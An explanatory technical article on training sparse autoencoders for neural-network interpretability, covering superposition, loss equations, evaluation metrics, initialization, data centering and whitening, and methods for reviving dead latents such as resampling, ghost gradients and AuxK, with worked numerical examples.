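# Dictionary learning on neural networks: how training heuristics shape which concepts are found

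## What a sparse autoencoder is and where its training involves choices

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activation vectors, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. An SAE learns many directions in the space of these vectors and rebuilds each vector by adding up a few of them. Researchers then look at the text on which each direction is active and try to match it to a concept, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences or adverbs of frequency.

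The general problem is called dictionary learning, and it is older than language models. The dictionary is the collection of directions. It depends on both the network under study and how the SAE was trained, so claiming that a network "has" a certain concept requires telling the two influences apart.

### Neurons and superposition

Many of a network's neurons, the individual units whose activations make up the vector, respond to unrelated inputs, which makes them hard to interpret even though they would be the most natural things to read. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An annotator on the project scored neurons for interpretability from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the annotator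 could not form any hypothesis about it.

The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a network with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

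Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When the features were dense (on most of the time), the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

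Packing features into a pentagon makes them interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a feature at strength 1 adds 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour. It also adds −0.81 to the readouts of the two far corners, which the ReLU removes. A more serious error occurs when the two features on either side of a third are both on at strength 1. Their sum points exactly at the third, with strength 0.62, so the resulting vector is the same as if only the middle feature were weakly on. But if each feature is on in a tenth of inputs, independently of the rest, any given pair is on together in only about one in a hundred inputs, and the extra capacity can be worth the occasional error.

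Mixed neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3 (about 0.82) if the neuron fires for only one feature and ln 2 (about 0.69) if it fires for two, so training favours the mixed neuron.

Researchers now dispute how far any of this describes the neurons of current language models. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had misread its classic examples of superposition. Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, though the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable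 Basis*, found a single or dominant role for most neurons in a later Qwen model, but also found some that are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. Even if individual neurons are readable, the model as a whole may not be. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons per token 23 open models need to keep their predictions nearly intact, and found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

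This argument concerns the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The residual stream has no neurons, and its axes are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have an identical model. Interpreting it therefore requires some way of choosing directions, and researchers train many of their SAEs on it.

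### The equations

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector x with d entries and computes m activations, where m is usually much larger than d:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

The decoder uses these to rebuild the vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

Here W_e and W_d are matrices of learned weights, and b_e and b_d are learned offsets. A latent is one of the m hidden units. It has a row of W_e, which determines when it fires, and a column of W_d, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, keep the word "feature" for the concept a latent may stand for. This distinction is useful because a latent may not stand for any concept.

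Training adjusts all the weights to lower a loss, averaged over a large number of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes activations toward zero, and λ sets its strength. The decoder columns must have length 1. Otherwise, training could shrink every activation and lengthen every column to match, lowering the penalty without making the activations any sparser.

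Recovering 4,096 activations from 512 numbers involves far more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many solutions fit unless the activations are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero. Finding the sparsest solution exactly is computationally intractable in general. The encoder approximates it in a single step that takes little computation. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

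Their main SAE had 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons and was trained on 8 billion activation vectors. One latent responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

The decoder equation assumes that concepts are directions, that they combine by adding, and that a longer vector means more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reports experiments that count against this assumption. Hewitt trained a single vector that, when added to a model's activations, steers the model toward a different task at each of four strengths. An SAE would describe all four tasks with one latent at four activation levels.

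### How researchers score an SAE

L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. The loss does not contain it, because a count gives training no slope to follow; the sum of activations stands in for it. Explained variance measures the reconstruction. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide the squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation vector, and explained variance is one minus that ratio:

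$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average.

Neither number measures whether the latents make sense, so researchers also use auto-interpretability scoring. A language model is given passages on which a latent fires and writes a short explanation. A language model then predicts, from the explanation alone, how the latent behaves on new text. In simulation scoring, it predicts the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. Two other versions take less compute and require yes-or-no answers. In detection, the model predicts whether a passage makes the latent fire, and in fuzzing, whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones on which the latent fires. For SAEs with about 32,000 latents, Paulo and Belrose found an average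 score of 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5.

These scores can be misleadingly high when an explanation is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "all instances of stop" scores well for this feature under simulation.

### Two dictionaries for the same data

Suppose the activation vectors have two entries, and the data are eight equally common points on a circle, at the main compass directions. Two SAEs have four latents each. The latents in dictionary A point north, east, south and west, and those in dictionary B point northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. If each SAE's encoder rows equal its decoder columns and all offsets are zero, both SAEs reconstruct every point exactly.

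| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Input "north" | 1 × north | 0.71 × northeast + 0.71 × northwest |
| Input "northeast" | 0.71 × north + 0.71 × east | 1 × northeast |
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| L0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average sum of activations | 1.21 | 1.21 |

A and B have exactly the same loss. Someone who trained A would report that the network represents north and builds northeast from north and east, while someone who trained B would report the reverse. Both lists of latents would look sensible.

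A better optimizer would not help, because the best four-latent dictionary is always tied with another. Rotating a dictionary by 45° leaves its loss unchanged, since the same rotation maps the eight points onto each other, but it always changes the four directions to a different set of four.

Using eight latents, one per compass point, would break the tie. This brings L0 and the average sum of activations down to 1, so the loss falls whether northeast is a concept in its own right or merely north and east together. In the extreme case, Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by covering the space with latents, but its dictionary would have no structure. Real activations are less symmetric than a compass, and under certain formal conditions the data do determine a single dictionary, but the loss alone does not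 guarantee this.

### Why training need not end in one answer

Training starts from some set of weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the loss. An SAE's loss is non-convex, with many separate valleys, and the starting weights affect which one training reaches. If the loss were convex, shaped like a single bowl, every starting point would lead to the same lowest value, and averaging the weights of two equally good solutions could never give a worse one. Swapping the positions of dictionary A's north and south latents in the weight matrices gives an SAE that computes exactly the same function. But if we average the two sets of weights, north and south cancel to zero in both positions, and the averaged SAE can no longer rebuild either point.

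The swap also illustrates the other reason, permutation symmetry. Latents have no natural order, so an SAE with 4,096 of them has more than 10^13,000 equivalent arrangements. These differences are harmless, but they mean that latent 17 in one run has no particular relation to latent 17 in another, so latents have to be matched before runs can be compared. By contrast, no reordering turns dictionary A into dictionary B. Paulo and Belrose observe that hoping to list all the features in a model seems to presuppose one objective decomposition, and they test this assumption by changing only the starting weights.

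Whoever trains an SAE has to settle at least the following:

- The initialization sets the encoder and decoder weights from which training starts, at random or with help from the data.
- Some latents stop firing during training, and the method for reviving them determines where they point next.
- The activation function turns the encoder's raw outputs into activations, for instance by zeroing the negative ones (ReLU) or by keeping only the k largest (TopK).
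- The sparsity level, which λ or k controls, fixes roughly how many latents may share the work of rebuilding one input.
- The width is the number of latents, which Bricken and colleagues varied from 512 to 131,072 for the same layer.
- The data are the texts that supply the activation vectors, along with their quantity and order.
- The seed fixes the random draws, above all the starting weights.

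### Three questions in "is this feature real?"

People who ask whether a feature is real may be asking whether it appears again in another training run, whether it depends on what the network learned, or whether the network uses it, and each question needs a separate experiment.

Researchers check whether a feature recurs by training again with a different seed and looking for a close counterpart. Bricken and colleagues used a stricter test in which they also retrained the language model. The typical latent's activity had a correlation of 0.72 with its nearest counterpart in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This rules out luck in a single run, but the feature could still come from the training procedure, which can produce the same error every time. In a replication published with the paper, Neel Nanda found that more than half of the latents almost never fired, and that nearly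 all of these shared one encoder direction, which reappeared across seeds. Nanda thought the direction reflected something true about the model but could not interpret it, whereas Bricken and colleagues regard the cluster of very rarely firing latents in their own SAEs as an artifact of training.

Testing whether a feature depends on learning requires a null baseline, which applies the same procedure to a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their language model and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". A single-token latent in the original network is therefore weak evidence of anything the network learned, even if it reappears reliably. A good explanation of a latent doesn't show that it depends on learning either. In the simulation test, the shuffled network's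 latents had a higher median score than the real network's because single-token latents are so easy to explain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found similar scores for trained and random networks in many settings.

Whether the network uses a latent is a causal question, so testing it requires an intervention. One can subtract the latent's contribution from the activation vector and run the rest of the network, or fix the latent at a high value and read the text the network generates. Subtracting the Arabic latent made the network worse at predicting Arabic characters, and fixing it at a high value produced text that fitted its interpretation. The SAE gets no information about what later layers do with an activation vector, so this agreement is independent evidence that the latent represents something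 in the network's computation.

Testing whether a latent affects the output still does not identify a unique dictionary. Suppose the next layer of the compass network responds only to how far north a point lies. Subtracting dictionary A's north latent changes the output, and so does subtracting dictionary B's northeast latent. Both latents pass the test, yet a second training run could return either dictionary.

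## Initializing the dictionary

An SAE's dictionary starts as a set of random directions. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which documents Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, describes a typical procedure. It draws each decoder vector at random and rescales it to length 1, then copies the decoder's transpose into the encoder, so that each latent's encoder row initially equals its decoder vector. The biases start at zero, and during training the decoder bias is subtracted from every activation vector before encoding.

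### The reason for each step

The starting weights are random because two latents with the same weights would receive the same updates and stay identical. Random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so they spread out over the space without any information about the data. Fixing their length at 1 keeps the sparsity penalty effective, as the previous section explained, and the Gemma Scope team restored this length after every update. The starting length seems to matter less. Wang, Ge and colleagues searched for the best value in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2026) and found little difference within a reasonable range. The comparison SAEs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) start at a length of 0.1.

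Copying the decoder into the encoder is known as tied initialization. If a latent's encoder row and decoder vector are the same unit vector w, its activation w·x is the multiple of w that best reconstructs x from that latent alone. If the encoder row were unrelated, the latent would detect one direction in x but add a different one to the reconstruction. Wang and colleagues, citing Gao and colleagues, call this step crucial for reducing dead latents, which never fire over some long run of tokens. The matrices are tied only at initialization, and Paulo and Belrose note that they can diverge during training.

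The decoder bias is the origin for all of an SAE's directions, and researchers have been inconsistent in how they initialize it. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trace this history in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. Bricken and colleagues initialized the bias to the mean of the data, but later SAEs from Anthropic, where they worked, omitted this step. Gao and colleagues centered their data and said only that centering helps training.

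Many recipes also normalize the inputs so that the same learning rates and sparsity settings work for layers whose activations differ in size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) normalize with the mean and standard deviation of an initial batch, and fold both into the SAE's weights after training.

### Latents that are dead before the first update

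Suppose one entry of the activation vector is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If all biases are zero, a latent's pre-activation (the number that enters the activation function) is w·x. A weight of +0.01 on the large entry contributes about +10 to this number. The other entries together contribute an amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the latent fires on every input. If the weight is −0.01, the large entry contributes about −10 and the latent never fires.

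The same split works for any data. Simon and colleagues write each activation vector as the mean μ plus a deviation from it:

$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal depends on what the input contains. Because w_i is a random unit vector in d dimensions, its product with any fixed vector is approximately normal, with a standard deviation equal to that vector's length divided by √d. Across latents, the shift therefore has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. For a typical latent, the signal's standard deviation across inputs is ‖σ‖/√d, where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. The ratio of the two does not depend on d:

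$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

A latent is dead under a ReLU if its shift is so negative that the signal never lifts it above zero. In 100,000 draws from a normal distribution, the largest is typically about 4.26 standard deviations above the mean, so the latent is dead if its shift lies below −4.26‖σ‖/√d. The share of latents for which this holds is

$$P(\text{dead under ReLU}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

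where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. As γ grows, this approaches Φ(0), or one half. The signal no longer matters, and every latent that happens to point away from the mean is dead.

TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations on each input, makes this much worse. When the shifts dominate, they also determine the ranking, so TopK keeps the same k latents for every input. The remaining share of the n latents, 1 − k/n, never fires. With k = 64 and n = 16,384, that is about 99.6%. The other 64 latents fire on every input, so they carry almost no information about any particular one. For large but finite γ, the share of latents that never fire is approximately Φ(t − 4.26/γ), where t is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability k/n, here 2.66.

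| γ | Never above zero | Never among the top 64 of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 96.5% |
| 15 | 39% | 99.1% |
| No limit | 50% | 99.6% |

The formula assumes that the signal is roughly normally distributed. In some layers of ESM3, a protein model, the most extreme inputs reach 8 standard deviations or more and activate latents that the formula classifies as dead.

### How often this happens, and why training is slow to fix it

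Simon and colleagues measured γ and the share of dead latents at initialization for 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for latents that never pass the ReLU and 0.89 for latents that never reach the top k. On synthetic data, where they could set γ directly, the share of dead latents always rose with γ.

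The problem is much rarer in language models. After training with identical settings, almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, compared with 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. In ESM3, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. For each language model the team trained SAEs on, they found a learning rate that left no dead latents, so dead latents in a language-model SAE often need another explanation.

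Latents that start above zero but outside the top k usually recover, because training reduces the activations of the dominant latents. A latent stuck below zero recovers less easily, because it receives no gradient on its own weights and only a change in the bias can raise it above zero. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these latents never recovered.

The bias learns slowly, partly because its gradient does not grow with the mean. The gradient on an encoder weight does, since it includes the input as a factor. The live latents therefore learn to rebuild the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have moved the bias. At γ of about 20, the bias in the synthetic runs had covered about 90% of the distance to the mean after 2 million steps. In SAEs for AlphaFold3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, it had covered less than 0.3% after 100,000 steps.

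### Centering the data

Starting the decoder bias at μ removes the shift from every pre-activation. At initialization, this cut the share of dead features from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3.

The mean can be a poor center because a few tokens with very large activations can pull it far from the typical token. Simon and colleagues prefer the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. The mean and the geometric median are nearly the same for 15 of their 19 models. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead at initialization without centering, 92% were dead when centering on the mean, and none were dead when centering on the median.

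Centering also affects which concepts an SAE finds. The team counted how many of 187 biological concepts from a protein database had at least one latent that predicted them well (an F1 score above 0.7). For an SAE with 8,192 latents on ESM3, centering raised the count from 73 to 127. A centered SAE with 2,048 latents found 100, more than the uncentered one four times its size. On synthetic data, centering raised the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent from 0.38 to 0.97.

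Much of the gain on ESM3 probably comes from having more live latents. But more live latents don't always mean more concepts. Normalizing each token's activation vector without centering the data reduced the share of dead latents on ESM3 to about 20%, yet the resulting SAE found fewer concepts than the untreated one.

### Whitening

Centering still leaves many latents dead when nearly all the variation lies along a few directions. In one layer of Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of 4,096 principal components (perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them) account for 99% of the variance. Random latents that line up with those four have the largest pre-activations on almost every input, so the rest rarely reach the top k. Centering reduced the share of dead latents at initialization only from 96% to 73%.

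Whitening brought it to zero. It subtracts the mean, rotates the data onto the principal components and divides each one by its standard deviation:

$$z = D^{-1/2} E^{\top} (x - \mu)$$

The columns of E are the principal components, and D holds their variances. After whitening, every direction has the same variance and no two entries are correlated. Dividing each original entry by its standard deviation instead leaves the correlations in place, and on Evo1 this left 49% of latents dead.

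Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained SAEs to encode and decode whitened vectors, and undid the whitening before computing the reconstruction error. Whitening lowered explained variance from 0.81 to 0.77 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.84 to 0.79 for TopK SAEs, but it made single latents better detectors. The accuracy of a classifier given only the best latent for each of 35 yes-or-no tasks rose from about 0.76 to 0.81 for both SAE types.

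Their other gains depend on the activation function. One test removes the latents tied to one class and measures whether this disrupts that class without affecting the others. Whitening raised the ReLU score by 372%, from a very low 0.021 to 0.098, which is still below the 0.141 of TopK SAEs without whitening. For TopK, the change was not statistically significant.

Sarawatula and Klindt also argue that whitening makes the result less sensitive to the starting weights. They support this with a two-dimensional simulation in which the sparsest dictionary matched the true one only after whitening. Whitening can't have this effect on all data. The compass points from the previous section already have equal variance in every direction, so whitening only rescales them, and dictionaries A and B remain tied.

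Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related idea on GPT-2, comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds. They left the data unchanged but reweighted the reconstruction error, moving gradually from the ordinary error to one that counts all directions equally, as whitening would. More reweighting could reduce the share of latents that almost never recur in other runs, but it substantially lowered explained variance. Whitening may therefore make dictionaries more repeatable but worse at reconstruction.

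### Starting in the active subspace

Another remedy changes the starting directions instead of the data. Wang and colleagues developed it for attention outputs, the vectors that a transformer's attention layers add to the residual stream. They used the effective rank to measure how many dimensions these vectors occupy in practice. To compute it, they scaled the singular values of the centered data (which measure the spread along each principal component) to sum to 1 and took the exponential of their entropy. The result is d if all d directions are equally strong and 1 if the data lie on a line. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those trained on activations with lower effective rank had more dead latents.

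Active-subspace initialization first finds the strongest principal components, usually 768 of 4,096. It then projects the random decoder vectors onto the space these components span and copies the result into the encoder. Once training begins, the latents can move outside that space.

For a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 50, trained on attention outputs from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, the average number of dead latents over three seeds fell from 16,144 to 4, and the normalized reconstruction error fell from 0.334 to 0.317. An auxiliary loss designed to revive latents left 55 dead, with an error of 0.322. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made everything worse, so the benefit depends on choosing directions in which the data vary.

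With a million latents, the new initialization cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%, but only when used with SparseAdam, an optimizer that skips updates to inactive latents. Ordinary optimizers carry over momentum from old gradients, which can push a latent in the wrong direction when it next fires. Without SparseAdam, the new initialization left more latents dead at this scale than the auxiliary loss did, though reconstruction was still better.

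The method made little difference on the residual stream, where most language-model SAEs are trained. It also failed when training began with many active latents per input and gradually reduced the number, because the directions drifted out of the active subspace early on. Wang and colleagues leave open why low rank and dead latents are correlated. The Evo1 result suggests that uneven variance is one cause in TopK SAEs, since evening it out eliminated the dead latents at initialization.

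There is less evidence on whether active-subspace initialization changes which concepts appear. In a blind rating of 50 latents from each kind of SAE, 17 with the initialization and 18 without it received the top score for a consistent pattern, and the overall difference was not significant. Reconstruction error was also nearly the same in the directions that the initialization left out. These checks suggest that the extra latents are about as interpretable as the others and that the SAE did not lose coverage. Neither check compares the dictionaries latent by latent, so the extra latents could represent new concepts or finer divisions of old ones.

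### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

Starting weights can also create agreement between dictionaries. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used the Gemma Scope SAEs to study whether features persist from one layer to the next. They matched latents in different layers one-to-one, minimizing the squared difference between the paired weights after adjusting for the larger activations in later layers. A language model then compared the written descriptions of each pair. It rated almost no pairs as having the same meaning in the first layers, but more after the tenth. Balagansky and colleagues concluded that features persist over several layers.

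Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. They concluded that the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues likely depended on the shared seed.

Two SAEs trained on neighbouring layers with the same seed and width would normally start from identical weights. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream also hold similar activations, since each layer only adds to what is already there. Latent 17 therefore starts in the same direction in both SAEs and trains on similar data. If the loss has several equally good minima, the two runs are more likely to end in corresponding ones. In the compass example, both layers might produce dictionary A, whereas separate seeds could have given A for one layer and B for the other. The dictionaries would really match across layers, but this would not be evidence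 that the network represents north rather than northeast.

Some results suggest that the match between layers is not purely an artifact of the shared seed. When Balagansky and colleagues paired latents by index alone, latent 17 with latent 17, the error was high for all the SAE weights. Most latents had evidently not stayed close to the same-numbered latent in the next layer, although an average could hide a minority that did. The early layers also did not agree, despite the shared seed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the GPT-2 latents with a counterpart in the next layer are mostly those that also recur when the seed changes, which suggests that much of the agreement between layers comes from the network.

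None of this shows how much the shared seed contributed in Gemma 2. To measure that, one could retrain the SAE for one layer from a new seed, match it to its neighbours again and count how many pairs disappear.

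## Reviving latents that never fire: resampling and auxiliary losses

A latent that starts alive can still die during training, and the ordinary loss cannot revive it. Researchers have devised several procedures for reviving dead latents, and the choice of procedure can affect which concepts an SAE finds.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

Let a_i be a latent's pre-activation, w_i its encoder row, d_i its decoder vector and e = x − x̂ the reconstruction error. For the ReLU SAE of the first section, the gradients of the loss are

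$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i(x)\, e \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} (\lambda - 2\, d_i \cdot e)\,(x - b_d) & \text{if } a_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When a latent does not fire, the gradients on its encoder weights, decoder weights and encoder bias are all zero. The same holds under TopK for a latent outside the top k. If a latent is silent on every input, its weights stop changing, whether it died during training or was dead at initialization.

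The second formula also shows how latents die. Gradient descent raises an activation only if d_i·e is greater than λ/2, that is, only if the decoder vector points far enough along the error to outweigh the sparsity penalty. A latent without a useful direction fails this condition on most inputs, so gradient descent lowers its activation nearly every time it fires. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for February 2024 describe this as the penalty killing off features before they find a useful direction.

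Bricken and colleagues found that more latents died with high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training. Marks (2023), in *Some Open Source Dictionaries and Dictionary Learning Infrastructure*, found that too many latents died in the first few steps under the Adam optimizer, before its running averages had settled, and fixed this by gradually raising the learning rate.

Dead latents become more common as dictionaries grow. With k = 32, the average latent fires once in 1,024 tokens if the SAE has 32,768 latents, but once in 62,500 if it has 2 million. Longer training makes up only part of the difference. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-2 small grows roughly as n^0.6, where n is the number of latents. If n doubles and k stays fixed, the average latent therefore fires about 24% fewer times over the whole run. Ayonrinde (2024),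 in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, describes a cycle in which a latent that fires rarely gets few updates, stays less useful and fires even less.

Published death rates are hard to compare because papers use different cut-offs for calling a latent dead. Bricken and colleagues revived latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activation vectors. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead after 10 million tokens without firing. A latent that fires once in 50 million tokens would probably count as dead only under the second rule.

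### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues gave dead latents new weights at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run. Each time, the procedure was as follows:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
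4. Rescale that input to length 1 and use it as the latent's decoder vector.
5. Point the encoder row in the same direction, at 0.2 times the average length for live latents, and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight that changed.

The encoder row's small norm makes the new latent fire weakly, and only on inputs like the one drawn, which limits interference with the rest of the dictionary. Resampling still caused spikes in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

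Squaring the loss makes resampling much more likely to draw the worst-reconstructed inputs, but these may not contain a missing concept. Suppose one activation vector is twice as long as another and the SAE's reconstruction error is the same fraction of each vector's length. The longer one has four times the squared error, so it is 16 times as likely to be drawn (ignoring the sparsity penalty). Resampling therefore favours tokens with large activations unless the inputs are normalized.

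The new decoder vector is also the whole input, including the parts that the dictionary already reconstructs well. If an SAE represents Arabic but not legal language, a latent resampled on an Arabic contract starts as a mixture of the two, and later training has to separate them. Because an input is drawn separately for each dead latent, several latents can get similar inputs and start as near-duplicates.

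Bricken and colleagues report that resampling lowered the loss and increased the number of latents that fired often enough that they were probably interpretable. It also worked better than giving dead latents fresh random weights. They call the evidence for their training choices anecdotal because they ran no rigorous ablations.

### Ghost gradients

Ghost gradients, which Jermyn and Templeton introduced in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024, add a term to the loss that moves dead latents gradually, rather than in one jump as resampling does. The method runs the SAE a second time using only the dead latents, those that have not fired for 2 million samples, and compares their output with the error from the normal run.

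The second run replaces the ReLU with an exponential, which is positive and has a positive slope everywhere, so a latent gets a gradient however negative its pre-activation is. The method then rescales the dead latents' combined output to half the length of the error. This makes the output always too short, so the gradient tends to raise the pre-activations until the latents fire. The method also scales the extra loss term to match the ordinary reconstruction loss.

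SAEs trained with ghost gradients had few dead latents, often none, and did at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live latents. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute, but Anthropic still thought them worthwhile because more than half the latents in very large SAEs could be dead even with resampling.

Anthropic stopped using ghost gradients within about three months. In February 2024, it reported a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training. The bug had improved the training loss, which suggests that some of the method's benefit did not come from reviving dead latents. The method helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early tests on larger ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for March 2024 reported that other changes to training had superseded several earlier interventions, and both notes on ghost gradients now refer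 readers to that update.

By April 2024, Anthropic was using neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. Its new training method, described in that month's *Circuits Updates*, raises λ from zero over the first 5% of training. This should help latents survive, because even a slightly useful direction satisfies the condition d_i·e > λ/2 while λ is small. The method also lets decoder vectors take any length and multiplies each activation by its decoder vector's length in the penalty. Anthropic did not test every change separately, so it is unclear which of them kept latents from dying.

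Dead latents remained a problem at larger scales. Gao and colleagues noted in 2024 that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in an Anthropic SAE published that year were live.

### AuxK

Gao and colleagues simplified the idea behind ghost gradients into an auxiliary loss called AuxK. On each input, it selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, and uses their decoder vectors to build an estimate ê of the error e. The total loss becomes

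$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

where α is typically 1/32. The extra term reuses the encoder's output from the main pass, so it adds only about 10% to the compute.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that up to 90% of latents died without any remedy. With AuxK and tied initialization, only 7% were dead in the paper's largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4. In an ablation using SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, these two measures together accounted for most of the improvement. With either or both, the number of dead latents generally rose sharply early in training and then fell.

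It is less clear that AuxK revives more latents than resampling does. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 with four rounds of resampling, and these had about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer.

AuxK may also fail to revive some dead latents. If the code applies a ReLU to the auxiliary activations, a latent with a negative pre-activation on every input still gets no gradient. Ghost gradients avoid this problem by using an exponential instead of a ReLU.

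### One step of AuxK in numbers

Consider a TopK SAE with k = 1, no biases and two latents. The live latent's encoder row and decoder vector are both (1, 0). On the input x = (1, 3), its activation is 1, so the SAE reconstructs (1, 0) and leaves the error e = (0, 3). The dead latent has encoder row (0.1, 0.2) and decoder vector (0.8, 0.6). Its pre-activation is 0.7, less than the live latent's 1, so it does not fire and the ordinary loss does not update it.

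AuxK uses the dead latent to estimate the error:

$$\hat{e} = 0.7 \times (0.8,\ 0.6) = (0.56,\ 0.42) \qquad r = e - \hat{e} = (-0.56,\ 2.58)$$

Gradient descent moves the decoder vector along r, the part of the error still unexplained, and the encoder row along x. If the learning rate times α is 0.05, the updates are

$$\Delta d = 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.7 \times r = (-0.04,\ 0.18) \qquad \Delta w = 2 \times 0.05 \times (d \cdot r) \times x = (0.11,\ 0.33)$$

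| | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder row | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.21, 0.53) |
| Decoder vector, rescaled to length 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.70, 0.72) |
| Angle between decoder vector and error e | 53° | 44° |
| Pre-activation on x | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Squared error of the SAE on x | 9 | 3.0 |

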